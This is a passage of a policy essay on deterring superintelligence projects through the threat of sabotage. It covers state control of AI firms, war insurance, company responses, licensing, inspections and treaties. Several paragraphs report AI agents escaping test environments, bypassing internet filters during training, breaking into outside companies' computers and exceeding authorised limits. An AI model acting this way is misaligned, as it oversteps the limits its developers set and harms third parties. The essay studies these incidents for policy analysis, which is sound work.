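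Chinese companies also use computing that Beijing can't easily inspect. Smugglers have brought in large numbers of restricted Nvidia chips, which don't appear in Chinese import records. Beijing is also pushing some computing abroad. Most of the H200s that Washington has licensed for ByteDance and Tencent must stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* (Global Times) reports that the commerce ministry has promised automatic export licences for computing centres that Chinese companies run overseas. Beijing could still give orders to the parent company, but its inspectors would need another government's permission to check a data centre in Malaysia.

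Alibaba said in September that it plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Its chief executive has named superintelligence as the long-term goal. ChinaTalk points out that the October proposal gives companies a reason to release their largest models quickly, before the rules become final, because the controls wouldn't cover technology that is already public.

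Beijing may not want to slow its AI companies down either. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims to have AI agents and smart devices in use almost everywhere by 2030. Delaney adds that more influential people in China than in the United States doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Officials who don't believe a recursion could happen have little reason to forbid one, except to placate a foreign power that does.

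Washington has already asked Beijing to restrain its AI companies on a smaller matter. In July 2026 American officials complained to Chinese regulators that Chinese developers were training models on the output of American ones, a practice called distillation. The regulators defended it as standard and promised nothing concrete, according to The Standard's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which also found documents showing that Beijing encourages distillation. The obstacle was plainly that Beijing didn't want to act, but the complaint carried no threat of sabotage, so it is weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to one.

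### Models that nobody can recall

Most leading Chinese developers publish the weights of their models, so anyone with enough computers can run and modify them. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* notes that withdrawing a published model would have no practical effect, because copies would remain online. The October proposal reflects this by not restricting public technology.

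Open weights make it less useful to restrain a single company. Suppose a Chinese company is six months ahead of its nearest domestic competitor when Beijing orders it to stop. If it has kept its best model secret, the order sets China back by up to six months. If it published the model's weights a week earlier, China loses much less time because the competitor can build on them. A company in California can build on them too. Sabotaging the leader would be less effective for the same reason.

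But a published model provides only part of what others need to continue the research. ChinaTalk explains that developers usually keep their training data and training code private, and a recursion would also need an enormous number of chips. A company's best unpublished system may also be well ahead of anything it has released. Beijing could therefore still hold back further advances, even though it can't withdraw models that are already public.

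Beijing seems undecided about how far to allow open releases. In a speech on 17 July, President Xi Jinping called for openness and then for "security and controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that the government is serious about both and hasn't decided how to balance them. The government has promised automatic licences for open-source releases, but Alibaba published its newest Qwen model without the weights.

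### How each government could misread the other

If American officials think Beijing controls every Chinese company, they will treat each company's project as Chinese policy, whatever the law says about responsibility. That gives Beijing a strong reason to watch its companies closely, which helps deterrence. But the same belief becomes dangerous when a company disobeys, because American officials will think Beijing is lying when it says it didn't approve the project.

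If Beijing says it has ordered an AI project to stop but the project continues, American analysts' judgment of whether Beijing is lying will depend on how likely they already thought it was that Beijing could control the company. Suppose, using invented numbers, they believe that a government in full control would stage such a deception 20 percent of the time, and that a company outside its control would defy the order half the time. Analysts who started with a 90 percent chance that Beijing was in control should conclude that there is a 78 percent chance it is lying. Those who started with a 50 percent chance should conclude that there is only a 29 percent chance.

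Beijing would also find it humiliating to admit that a company had ignored the Party. It might prefer to say nothing while it dealt with the company privately, and a worried rival would take the silence as confirmation that Beijing backed the company. If Beijing expects Washington to blame it anyway, it has less to gain from trying to restrain its companies.

Chinese officials may make the same mistake about American companies. Some feared in the summer of 2026 that the United States would use Anthropic's Mythos model to find weaknesses in Chinese software, according to Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*. That fear is reasonable, but it could easily lead them to assume that Washington directs Anthropic, which was in court against the Pentagon at the time.

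The Fable order could encourage Beijing to overestimate Washington's control over AI companies. If Washington later said that it had no legal power to stop a training run, Chinese officials might think it was unwilling to do so. They could also underestimate that control and conclude from the companies' lawsuits that they can't rely on any American promise of restraint. Either belief would make sabotage more attractive, because Beijing would see no point in asking Washington to stop the project.

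### Proving restraint to each other

China probably has more power than the United States to stop a company, but less ability to show that it has done so. Both are among the four conditions for credible restraint.

| Evidence of restraint | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| A new rule | Slow to pass as a statute, but hard to repeal | Quick to issue and just as quick to withdraw |
| Companies' reactions | A lawsuit could reveal an order and its terms | Companies rarely fight the government in public |
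| Press and former staff | Likely to expose cheating | Censorship and fear would hide most of it |
| Released models | Mostly closed, so outsiders can only question them | Often open, so outsiders can take them apart |

Beijing could make its orders more believable by publishing them, naming the companies and punishing any that disobeyed. A secret instruction through a party committee might work just as well inside the company, but Americans would not know about it. Washington can more easily show that it has acted, but a lawsuit that proves an order exists may also end with a judge striking the order down.

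Open weights let foreigners examine Chinese AI unusually closely. The British government's AI Security Institute tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and saw it break out of its test environment, according to Ding and Anderson. A series of open releases gives a rival a rough idea of a company's progress, though testing them can't show what the company hasn't released. If Beijing restricts those releases in the name of safety, it will make China's AI harder to copy and misuse, but it will also remove some of the best evidence that a Chinese company is showing restraint.

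## How the threat of sabotage changes what companies do

A rival state can't count on Washington or Beijing to stop a company and prove that the company has stopped. Much therefore depends on how companies react to the threat of sabotage. The rival wants them to slow down, but they can also guard their computers better, spread them out, hide their progress, ask their government for protection or hurry to finish before an attack. Most of these responses would weaken deterrence.

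### Who bears the loss

A company that builds superintelligence first can expect enormous rewards. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) lists a larger market share, easier access to capital and perhaps geopolitical leverage. It quotes Elon Musk, who said he had dragged his feet on AI until he realised it would happen without him, and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator.

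The company would bear only a small part of the possible harm, because it can't pay out more than it owns. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. If an intelligence recursion had a 10 percent chance of doing that much damage, the expected harm would be $1.6 trillion. A company worth $1 trillion could expect to lose at most $100 billion, or one sixteenth of the expected harm. Anthropic will probably be worth more than $1 trillion when it sells shares, according to the CBS News article *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

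The company barely takes war into account. If China struck a data centre in Virginia and the United States struck back, the company would lose its building, but no law would make it pay for the war. That is why the company lost only 50 from an attack in the two-threshold example, while the state lost 300.

Executives can still care about more than their company's finances, and they would have to live through the war too. Friedman reports that Dario Amodei puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. According to Mowshowitz, a special share lets Anthropic's founders keep control of the company more or less indefinitely, so they could abandon a project that other shareholders wanted to continue. But executives who fear a catastrophe may also think the world is safer if they reach superintelligence before someone more careless does.

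### The price of war insurance

Insurance would make a company less afraid of sabotage, but insurance against attacks by a hostile state is scarce. Standard property, cyber and business-interruption policies typically exclude war damage, according to Hindustan Times' *Insurance That Covered Terror, Not War, Leaves Companies Rushing for Cover*. Companies must buy war cover separately, and many businesses in the Gulf had dropped it to save money because they thought the region was safe.

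The insurance broker Howden calls the Iranian strikes the first known deliberate wartime attack on commercial data centres, according to Világgazdaság's *Ripityára lőhetik a háborús övezetben rejtegetett amerikai adatközpontokat* (2026). Insurers therefore had very little experience to go on. In Hoffman's *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%* (2026), an executive at Aon, another broker, says insurers raised their prices and cut the amount they would cover.

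| War cover in the Gulf | Before the war | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly price of a $100 million policy | $250,000 | $5 million |
| Most cover available for one data centre | $3 billion | About $100 million |

The first phase of the Stargate campus in the Emirates will cost about $30 billion, so the largest policy available in April would have covered about 0.3% of that. Big data centres are hard to insure even against storms and fires. Hindustan Times' *Data centres are straining the insurance market* reports that the largest policies cover up to $8.5 billion, for projects worth up to $25 billion. Aon (2026) expanded its general data-centre programme to $5 billion in July, but its announcement mentions cover for terrorism, not war.

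A shortage of insurance strengthens deterrence, because the company bears more of its own loss. But the prices suggest that insurers think an attack on any one building is unlikely. To make money, an insurer must charge more than it expects to pay out. An analyst at S&P put the usual price at 6 to 8 percent of the insured value a year, which would imply less than a one-in-twelve chance of losing the whole building in a year, even during a war. In the two-threshold example, an uninsured company stopped only when the chance exceeded 0.67.

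These prices are for property of all kinds, and the low limits suggest that insurers didn't want much of the business even at 5 percent. The prices are also weak evidence of what it would cost to insure an American project that crosses a rival's redline. No insurer is known to have published a price for that risk.

An insurer that wants to refuse a claim for covert sabotage has to show that the attack falls under an exclusion. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled that a standard war exclusion didn't apply to a state-sponsored cyberattack, according to Browne Jacobson's *Middle East conflict could become costliest political violence loss on record*. Lloyd's of London had set new requirements for such exclusions in 2022, and Simmons & Simmons' *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* (2026) predicts that companies and insurers will re-examine them after the Gulf strikes. A company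 with an older policy might recover some of its money after an anonymous cyberattack, but a company hit by a missile would probably recover nothing without war cover. Anonymous sabotage might therefore frighten a company less than an open attack that did the same damage.

### What Anthropic told investors

Companies that sell shares to the public must tell investors what could go wrong. In Anthropic's prospectus, 93 of the 335 pages cover risks. CBS News reports that these include state-sponsored hackers and insiders who might steal the company's secrets. According to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, the prospectus also lists the risk that Anthropic's remaining capacity might not make up for the loss of a large data centre. A crisis over Taiwan could interrupt the company's supply of chips.

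Press accounts of the prospectus mention no warning that a foreign government might sabotage Anthropic to stop its research. Investors who relied on those accounts would have no reason to ask the company to slow down because of such a threat.

### Slowing down or speeding up

A company that slows down because it fears sabotage does what the rival wants, but it still has to pay its bills. Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its computing costs are fixed. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that slower growth could strain its finances and make default more likely, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. In the two-threshold example, if stopping costs the company 20 because it has to keep paying for chips it no longer needs, its threshold rises from 0.67 to 0.80.

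A company would lose less by giving up only the most dangerous research, because it could keep selling its existing models and use the chips this frees up to serve customers. This works better for a company that sees self-improving AI as one option among several than for Anthropic, which has told investors that it will lose to its rivals without such AI.

The threat could also make a company hurry. If the 0.4 chance of sabotage builds up steadily over a year, finishing in six months cuts it to about 0.23 and raises the company's expected gain from 40 to 66. The company could spend 20 more on chips and staff to finish early and still expect to gain more than if it took the full year. It would probably also do less safety testing, and most of the added danger would fall on other people.

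Speeding up is the worst response for everyone else, because it weakens deterrence and makes a loss of control more likely. A rival could discourage it by watching for faster work and responding sooner. If the monthly risk of sabotage doubled whenever the company worked twice as fast, the total risk would stay at 0.4, so hurrying would not make the company safer. But the rival would have to notice the change in speed, which is difficult even for reviewers inside the company. No company is publicly known to have sped up because of a foreign threat.

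### Security and the wish to keep projects vulnerable

AI companies have plenty of room to improve their security, which Hendrycks and Khoja call "remarkably lax" at most labs. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government. Gladstone learned that attackers had stolen intellectual property from one American AI data centre, and that an attempted attack could have shut another for months.

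A company that made its AI projects less vulnerable to sabotage would work against Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which depends on projects staying vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even a rumour that a project is being fortified could make a rival fear a bid for dominance.

*Superintelligence Strategy* also calls for strong protection of model weights, so that terrorists and small hostile states can't steal them. In principle a company could protect its weights and still be open to sabotage, by leaving its buildings exposed to missiles, which most terrorists don't have. In practice the two aims conflict, because staff checks and network monitoring that keep out a criminal gang also hinder a foreign intelligence service. Good security against theft therefore makes espionage and covert sabotage harder, which are the mildest steps on the escalation ladder.

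A rival that can't use the mild steps might give up or turn to the severe ones. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that a country with weak AI of its own, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Better security at the companies could therefore lead to fewer but more dangerous attacks.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that thorough protection would take so much time and effort that a company would fall behind its competitors. That is a good reason to expect few underground data centres soon. Brookings adds that air defences and reinforced buildings are costly and may not stop a sustained drone attack or protect the power supply. But companies will probably improve their digital security whatever strategists advise, because it protects their secrets as well as their computers. An executive who left the company open to sabotage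 for the sake of international stability would struggle to justify this to customers and shareholders.

### Spreading out or moving away

A company can also make a project harder to destroy by dividing it among several sites, but this helps only if the sites can work independently. Suppose a company spreads a project over five sites, and each attack has an 80 percent chance of destroying its target. If any one site can finish the work, the rival has a 33 percent chance of stopping the project. If the project needs three of the five sites, the rival's chance is 94 percent, higher than the 80 percent it would have against a single site. But the rival has to launch five attacks instead of one, which costs more and is harder to hide.

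The United Arab Emirates' revised plan for its AI campus would probably replace the single 26-square-kilometre site with a network of data centres across the country, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Officials also plan to add air defences. Construction of Stargate, the campus's first phase, will continue with some extra protection.

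*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends moving data centres far from cities, where an attack would endanger fewer people. Companies already build many of them in deserts and on farmland, so on this point their choices fit the proposal. A remote site strengthens deterrence slightly, because a rival can more credibly threaten an attack that would kill few people.

Investors could also leave a dangerous region, and in March many expected them to leave the Gulf. The chairman of Pure Data Centre Group, a developer, said he might slow investments that had looked excellent a week earlier, according to Dong-Ilbo's *AI 인프라 투자 몰리던 중동…美–이란 전쟁에 빅테크 투자 흔들* (2026). A consultant said money might go to northern Europe, India or South-East Asia instead. An analyst said that if the war lasted a couple of months, "you have to reassess just about everything", according to Liu and Eadicicco's *Trump helped build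 the Middle East’s AI ambitions* (2026). Meta's work on an undersea cable through the Gulf stopped, at least temporarily, according to Semafor's *Iran targets Gulf’s tech infrastructure* (2026).

Most of the companies stayed in the Gulf. By late October, construction on more than $100 billion of AI projects there had generally continued, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). Microsoft announced in September that it would invest more than $10 billion in the region by 2030, including $2 billion in new commitments. A consultant told EnterpriseAM that the boards of several international developers had become more cautious about investing further, so the threat may have discouraged some unannounced projects.

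Iran had threatened the companies directly. In late March its Revolutionary Guard named 18 of them as possible targets, and in October the speaker of its parliament warned "governments, funds, and firms" against giving land, money or energy to AI companies that help Iran's enemies. This is the closest thing to a real test of threatening companies directly, and the biggest American companies didn't leave even though Iran backed the threat with strikes.

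But Iran wanted the companies to stop helping its enemies, not to abandon a research project. The companies also had contracts and half-built sites to protect. In July the Trump administration gave them another reason to stay by allowing American companies in the Emirates to get advanced chips without export licences. Losing a Gulf data centre would also hurt a company much less than losing its main training site at home.

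### Secrecy and state protection

If fear of sabotage leads a company to hide its research, the company gains less from restraint. In the earlier example of false alarms, restraint lowered a company's risk of sabotage by 75 percentage points. If secrecy cut the share of recursions that the rival noticed from 80 to 40 percent, restraint would lower the risk by only 35 points. Secrecy therefore weakens deterrence, and it also leaves a company that has stopped with less evidence to prove it.

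Companies may also miss attacks or hide them. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the results of a training run are hard to predict even without interference, so a company may not notice sabotage. If it does notice, it may keep quiet to protect its reputation. Either way, the rival's warning never reaches the home government. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* argues that if governments could see security incidents, they would understand the threats better, and companies might improve their security to avoid embarrassment. Better understanding would help the indirect route, but better security would make sabotage harder.

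State protection makes a company bolder, but it may also make the government more cautious. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress agreed to share large terrorism losses with insurers, and it could do something similar for sabotaged data centres. Such cover raised the company's threshold in the two-threshold example, but it would also lower the government's. If the government took on 80 percent of the company's loss, it would lose 340 in an attack instead of 300, and its threshold would fall from 0.325 to about 0.295. It could also demand information about the company's research in return. Sharing losses weakens the direct route and slightly strengthens the indirect one, while effective air defences would weaken both.

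### What has made companies pause

Companies halted some of their most advanced work in 2026 for their own reasons. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for models OpenAI meant to deploy. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it had kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

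On 20 September another agent got past the filters meant to keep it off the internet during training and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in its additional safeguards. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

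Anthropic's models had also broken into other organisations' computers during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. The pause was narrow, and Anthropic still finished training three new models between July and October.

No report attributes any of these pauses to a foreign threat. That doesn't prove such a threat would fail, because no rival is publicly known to have told an American AI company to stop its research or face sabotage. The pauses show that a company can stop training quickly when its managers want to, even in the middle of a race. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped after their own systems had misbehaved, when customers and regulators could see the problem. A warning from Beijing about what a model might do later would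 be much easier to dismiss.

The companies also kept the right to decide when to start again. In February, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). Sabotage intended to slow Anthropic might therefore make it less likely to pause, because an attack that set the company back would also remove the lead its policy requires for a pause.

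### Slowing down together

If every company faced the same threat, they might all slow down without losing ground to each other. In the two-threshold example, a company that stops gets nothing because its competitors continue and take the prize. If they all slowed down, each could keep its customers and a chance of winning later. If that outcome is worth 60 to a company, it does better by slowing down whenever the chance of sabotage exceeds 0.27. A 0.4 chance is therefore enough to make it slow down, but not if it expects its competitors to continue.

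A shared threat could therefore sustain a slowdown, but each company would first have to believe that the others would join. The *Pacing the Frontier* letter and Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, seek such joint restraint without threats of sabotage. Amodei proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of development, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to only the first of these on its own. Mowshowitz likewise interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will accept the evaluators but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

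Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the essay and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. A chief executive can agree with an essay without giving anything up, and one large company that refuses to slow down can give the others a reason to continue.

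Hendrycks and colleagues are sceptical of voluntary pauses, arguing that armed forces want the same abilities that are supposed to trigger a pause and that nobody could verify that the other side had stopped. They think a threat of force could provide the missing penalty for cheating. But a rival state would be a poor enforcer. China, for example, would gain from crippling American companies even if they all kept their promises, and it wouldn't sabotage its own. If it threatened only American companies, they could slow down without losing ground to each other but would still lose ground to DeepSeek and Alibaba. A common slowdown under threat would require either similar American pressure on Chinese companies or an agreement between the two governments.

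### When a competitor gains from the attack

An actual attack is unlikely to hit every company equally. If it disables only the leader, the others can take its customers, hire its researchers and buy the chips it would have bought. Some of Anthropic's suppliers could benefit from an attack on Anthropic because they make competing models. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic already warns in its prospectus that these suppliers might favour their own products when they allocate computing power. If an attack destroyed some of the suppliers' data centres, they would have less computing power to spare for Anthropic.

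The prospect of such gains could encourage the companies behind the leader. Suppose a company in second place expects to earn 10 if the leader wins. If a rival attacks whichever company is in front, with a 0.4 chance of success each time, the second company may take the lead and then face the same risk. Its expected gain rises from 10 to 22, so a threat meant to slow the industry gives this company a stronger reason to stay in the race.

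There is little evidence on whether competitors would gain. It's unclear how many of Amazon's Gulf customers switched to another provider after the strikes. The US government's order in June took Anthropic's two best models off the market for 18 days, yet the company's revenue grew by 45 percent over the following quarter, according to Mowshowitz. Customers seem to tolerate a short interruption, but they would be less patient with one that lasted a year.

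An attack on one company might also hurt its competitors. Anthropic warned investors that a serious safety incident at any frontier company could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Sabotage could similarly raise every company's insurance costs and frighten lenders. Competitors would then gain customers but find it harder to pay for new data centres.

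A stronger threat of sabotage can remove the advantage of leading. If the chance of sabotage is 0.4, the leader expects to make 40, which is still more than the second company expects. At 0.6, both expect to make 10. Above 0.6, a company would rather let another one lead, so the leader might slow down until its competitors caught up. That would suit a rival state that feared one company getting far ahead, but it would also leave several companies close together at the frontier, and the rival would have to disable all of them to stop the work.

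## Arrangements that would tie companies to their states' commitments

A company under threat of sabotage may judge the risk differently from its government. Several proposals would leave companies less freedom to act on their own judgement by putting frontier AI under public ownership, a licence, foreign inspection or shared control. Each would make it more likely that a rival's threat influences the government or that the government influences the company, but would also create a new danger. Two other proposals, both from RAND researchers, rely more on surviving sabotage than on threatening it.

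### A government-run project

If the US government owned the country's frontier project, a rival would know whom to threaten. Officials could stop the work by instructing their own staff, and the company's reasons for continuing would no longer affect the decision. In the two-threshold example, the project would stop once the chance of sabotage passed the state's threshold of 0.325 rather than the company's 0.67.

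The United States did something similar with nuclear technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government a monopoly on fissile material and the plants that produced it. Companies still did much of the work. General Electric, for example, ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford under contract. A nationalised AI project could likewise keep Anthropic's engineers working while officials decided what to train. But the Constitution would require the government to pay for what it took, and Anthropic alone may be worth more than $1 trillion.

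Hendrycks and colleagues oppose an AI Manhattan Project, in which a government gathers its best researchers and most of its chips into one superintelligence programme, because rivals would see it as a bid for a strategic monopoly. They argue that the plan relies on rivals accepting permanent inferiority, or a risk of extinction, without trying to stop it. Strict security clearances would also keep many of the best researchers out of the project. The think tank MacroPolo found that researchers with first degrees from China made up 38 percent of the top AI talent at American institutions in 2022.

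Merging the companies would also give a rival one target instead of four. On the earlier figures, the rival's chance of halting all the country's frontier work in one round of attacks would rise from 41 to 80 percent. By MAIM's logic, this should strengthen deterrence, because the threat works best against a vulnerable project with an obvious owner. The objection is therefore mainly to the project's goal, and is much weaker against a government that takes over the companies to slow them down. But a rival might struggle to distinguish the two plans, because both would begin with the government seizing the data centres.

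*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a centralised project keep open the option of giving up the race and coordinating a delay with other countries. It also recommends that one of the Department of Energy's national laboratories develop ways of checking compliance with a treaty, including monitoring devices in chips, with Nvidia's help. These measures might reassure a rival, but a government gives up little by keeping the option open, and it would be strongly tempted not to use it if it thought it was about to win.

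### Licences that a government can withdraw

Licensing would keep the companies private but make the most dangerous work illegal without permission. Sam Altman told a Senate committee in May 2023 that an agency should license the most capable AI systems and be able to revoke those licences. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included a licensing body in a legislative framework that September, but Congress never enacted it.

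A licence could stop a recursion only if it covered a company's internal work as well as its products. The company might have to apply for one before starting a very large training run, or before letting AI do more than a set share of its research without human checks.

The authority to halt could work as it does in nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at American nuclear plants and can order a reactor to shut down immediately, and the owner can contest the order afterwards. In March 1979 it closed five reactors, though none of their pipes had broken, because engineers had used a faulty computer program to calculate whether the pipes would survive an earthquake.

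Licensing strengthens the government's hold on the company. In the two-threshold example, an expected penalty of 60 was enough to stop the company. The actual penalty must be 240 if inspectors catch one violation in four, but only 67 if resident inspectors catch nine in ten. Losing its licence would probably cost a frontier company more than 67.

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that an agency would have the expertise. Even METR, with weeks of inside access to Anthropic, could only roughly estimate the company's acceleration. Permanent inspectors would learn more than visitors, but they would still have to decide when heavy AI assistance had become a recursion.

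Licensing could also shift blame for a project from the company to the government. At present Washington can usually say it never approved a company's work. Once it had issued a licence, a rival state could reasonably treat the project as American policy. A government eager to win could even license its favourite company's recursion and call that regulation.

Some politicians want to go further than licensing. On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the MAIM proposal and is now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that humanity could lose control of superintelligence. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, reposted it and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The president would probably veto any such bill.

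### Inspectors in company data centres

A licence reassures a rival state only if that state trusts the agency that issues it. An international agreement could let foreign inspectors inspect companies directly, which would help a rival see what a company was doing and help a government prove that the company had stopped.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes two kinds of violation that inspectors would need to detect. A state might allow a data centre that broke agreed rules on size or location, or a company might carry out a forbidden training run inside a known data centre. The large American companies' sites are easy to find, so the main difficulty is knowing what happens inside them.

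In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why some technologies are hard to bring under arms control. Inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating without learning too many of the other side's secrets. They need more access when military and civilian uses look alike, and are likely to learn more secrets by accident when a technology is deeply integrated into the economy and the armed forces. Cooperation is hardest when both conditions hold. Frontier AI meets both, since the same chips train models and serve customers, and a single company may work for banks, hospitals and the Pentagon.

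The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the most useful precedent because its inspectors routinely visit private factories. In some inspections, the treaty lets a plant protect its secrets by covering equipment, removing papers and logging off computers. American law punishes companies that refuse to admit inspectors, but it bars inspectors from taking samples out of the country and lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. If the same exception applied to an AI agreement, a president could use it to keep Chinese inspectors out of the data centre that worried them most.

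In theory, AI inspectors could learn less than chemical inspectors do. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit (2023) proposed a method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*:

1. Each chip occasionally records a digital fingerprint of the model it is training.
2. The company keeps a log of the whole training run.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random and repeat short stretches of the training in a facility both sides trust, to check that the fingerprints match the log.

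The inspectors would then not need to take the model or its training data with them. If 5 percent of a company's chips had been used for undeclared work, a random check of 45 chips would have about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one, provided the company couldn't fake the fingerprints.

A recursion is harder to check than a single training run, because it also involves huge numbers of AI agents writing code and running small experiments. To someone monitoring the chips, much of this work would look like answering customers' questions. To tell the two apart, inspectors would have to know what the agents were working on, which is among the company's most important secrets.

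*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that many of the verification methods it covers could also enforce domestic rules. A licensing agency could therefore build an inspection system at home before foreigners joined it. But the survey assumes that governments strongly want to cooperate, which is a big assumption to make about the United States and China.

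### The MIRI draft

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have written a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the size that would require an export licence under China's October proposal. Companies would have to put any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s in a monitored facility. The coalition would also restrict research that contributes to frontier AI or undermines inspections, but as narrowly as possible, so that companies could still build safe AI for particular tasks.

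The draft would bar OpenAI and Anthropic from doing the work that made them valuable. This would greatly reduce the temptation to race, because every company in the coalition would face the same limits. But a home state would have to ask far more of its AI companies than any government has yet. The draft therefore proposes starting with transparency and confidence-building and working up to the full ban in stages.

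The draft names countries outside the agreement and secret state-backed projects inside it as two of the main dangers. A company that deceives its own government would be another. The draft acknowledges that its methods for detecting secret violations wouldn't prevent open ones. If a state left the agreement and let its companies resume, the others would have to decide again whether to use sanctions, sabotage or force.

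### Joint off-switches

An off-switch would give other governments an option short of an attack. Chips could require regularly renewed digital permission to run, or officials from both countries could control equipment that shuts down a data centre. Who can use the switch matters a great deal.

| Who can stop the computers | What it allows | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Either government | A rival can stop a project the home state supports | The country that is behind can stop the leader to catch up |
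| Both governments, acting together | Neither can misuse the switch alone | The home state can protect its own company |
| Either government, by refusing to renew permission | The project can't outlast the agreement | A diplomatic quarrel could shut down ordinary services |

An off-switch that either government can use is a form of sabotage that both have agreed to. It does much less damage than a missile, and the company can start again once the dispute is over. But a milder penalty deters only if it is more likely to be imposed. If a shutdown did the state no more harm than covert sabotage did in the two-threshold example, the rival would again have to be more than 87 percent likely to use it. A rival might well be that likely to use the switch, since doing so wouldn't start a war, but it might also use it in unrelated disputes, such as one over tariffs.

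Companies and governments have been hostile to the idea so far. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chips. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors or kill switches and shouldn't have them, because hackers could use them too. That is a good objection, and it would be stronger if one switch controlled many companies' data centres.

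### Multinational facilities

Governments could also put the most powerful computers in a few facilities that several states run together. In a 2023 paper, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only body allowed to develop advanced AI. Companies would have to give up frontier development or do it under the consortium's supervision. Member states could then watch the work directly, share responsibility for it and stop it without fighting a company in court.

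The idea resembles a proposal in the Acheson–Lilienthal report of 1946, in which American officials and scientists called for an international authority to own the world's dangerous nuclear plants. The authority would have spread the plants among several countries. If one country seized the plants on its soil, the others would have been warned and would still have had plants on theirs. The United States proposed a revised version, the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union rejected.

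A member state would be reluctant to sabotage a multinational facility where its own scientists worked, but those scientists would also learn from the other members' scientists. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor of the British, Dutch and German enrichment company Urenco, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, which used them for its bomb programme. If the facility stopped before dangerous research, a member could take what it had learned and finish the work alone. If the facility went on to build superintelligence, the members would have to agree on who controlled it, and countries outside would have the same reason to attack the facility as they would a national project.

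Building such facilities from scratch would also take years, so a new consortium would start far behind unless it gained control of the companies' existing data centres.

### Mutual restraint and riding out an attack

Mazarr thinks governments should promise not to attack each other's AI. He expects superintelligence to emerge through "a thousand incremental steps" and at different speeds in different fields, so that no country could suddenly dominate the rest. He also finds MAIM's threat hard to believe, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

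Mazarr calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally commit not to pre-empt each other's AI progress. The United States would also gather as much intelligence as possible, keep investing so that it didn't fall far behind, and make its society more resilient to AI-related attacks and accidents. Companies would be asked to disperse and protect their data centres, but not to stop anything. He also wants a system for reporting signs of lost control, which would presumably need the companies' cooperation.

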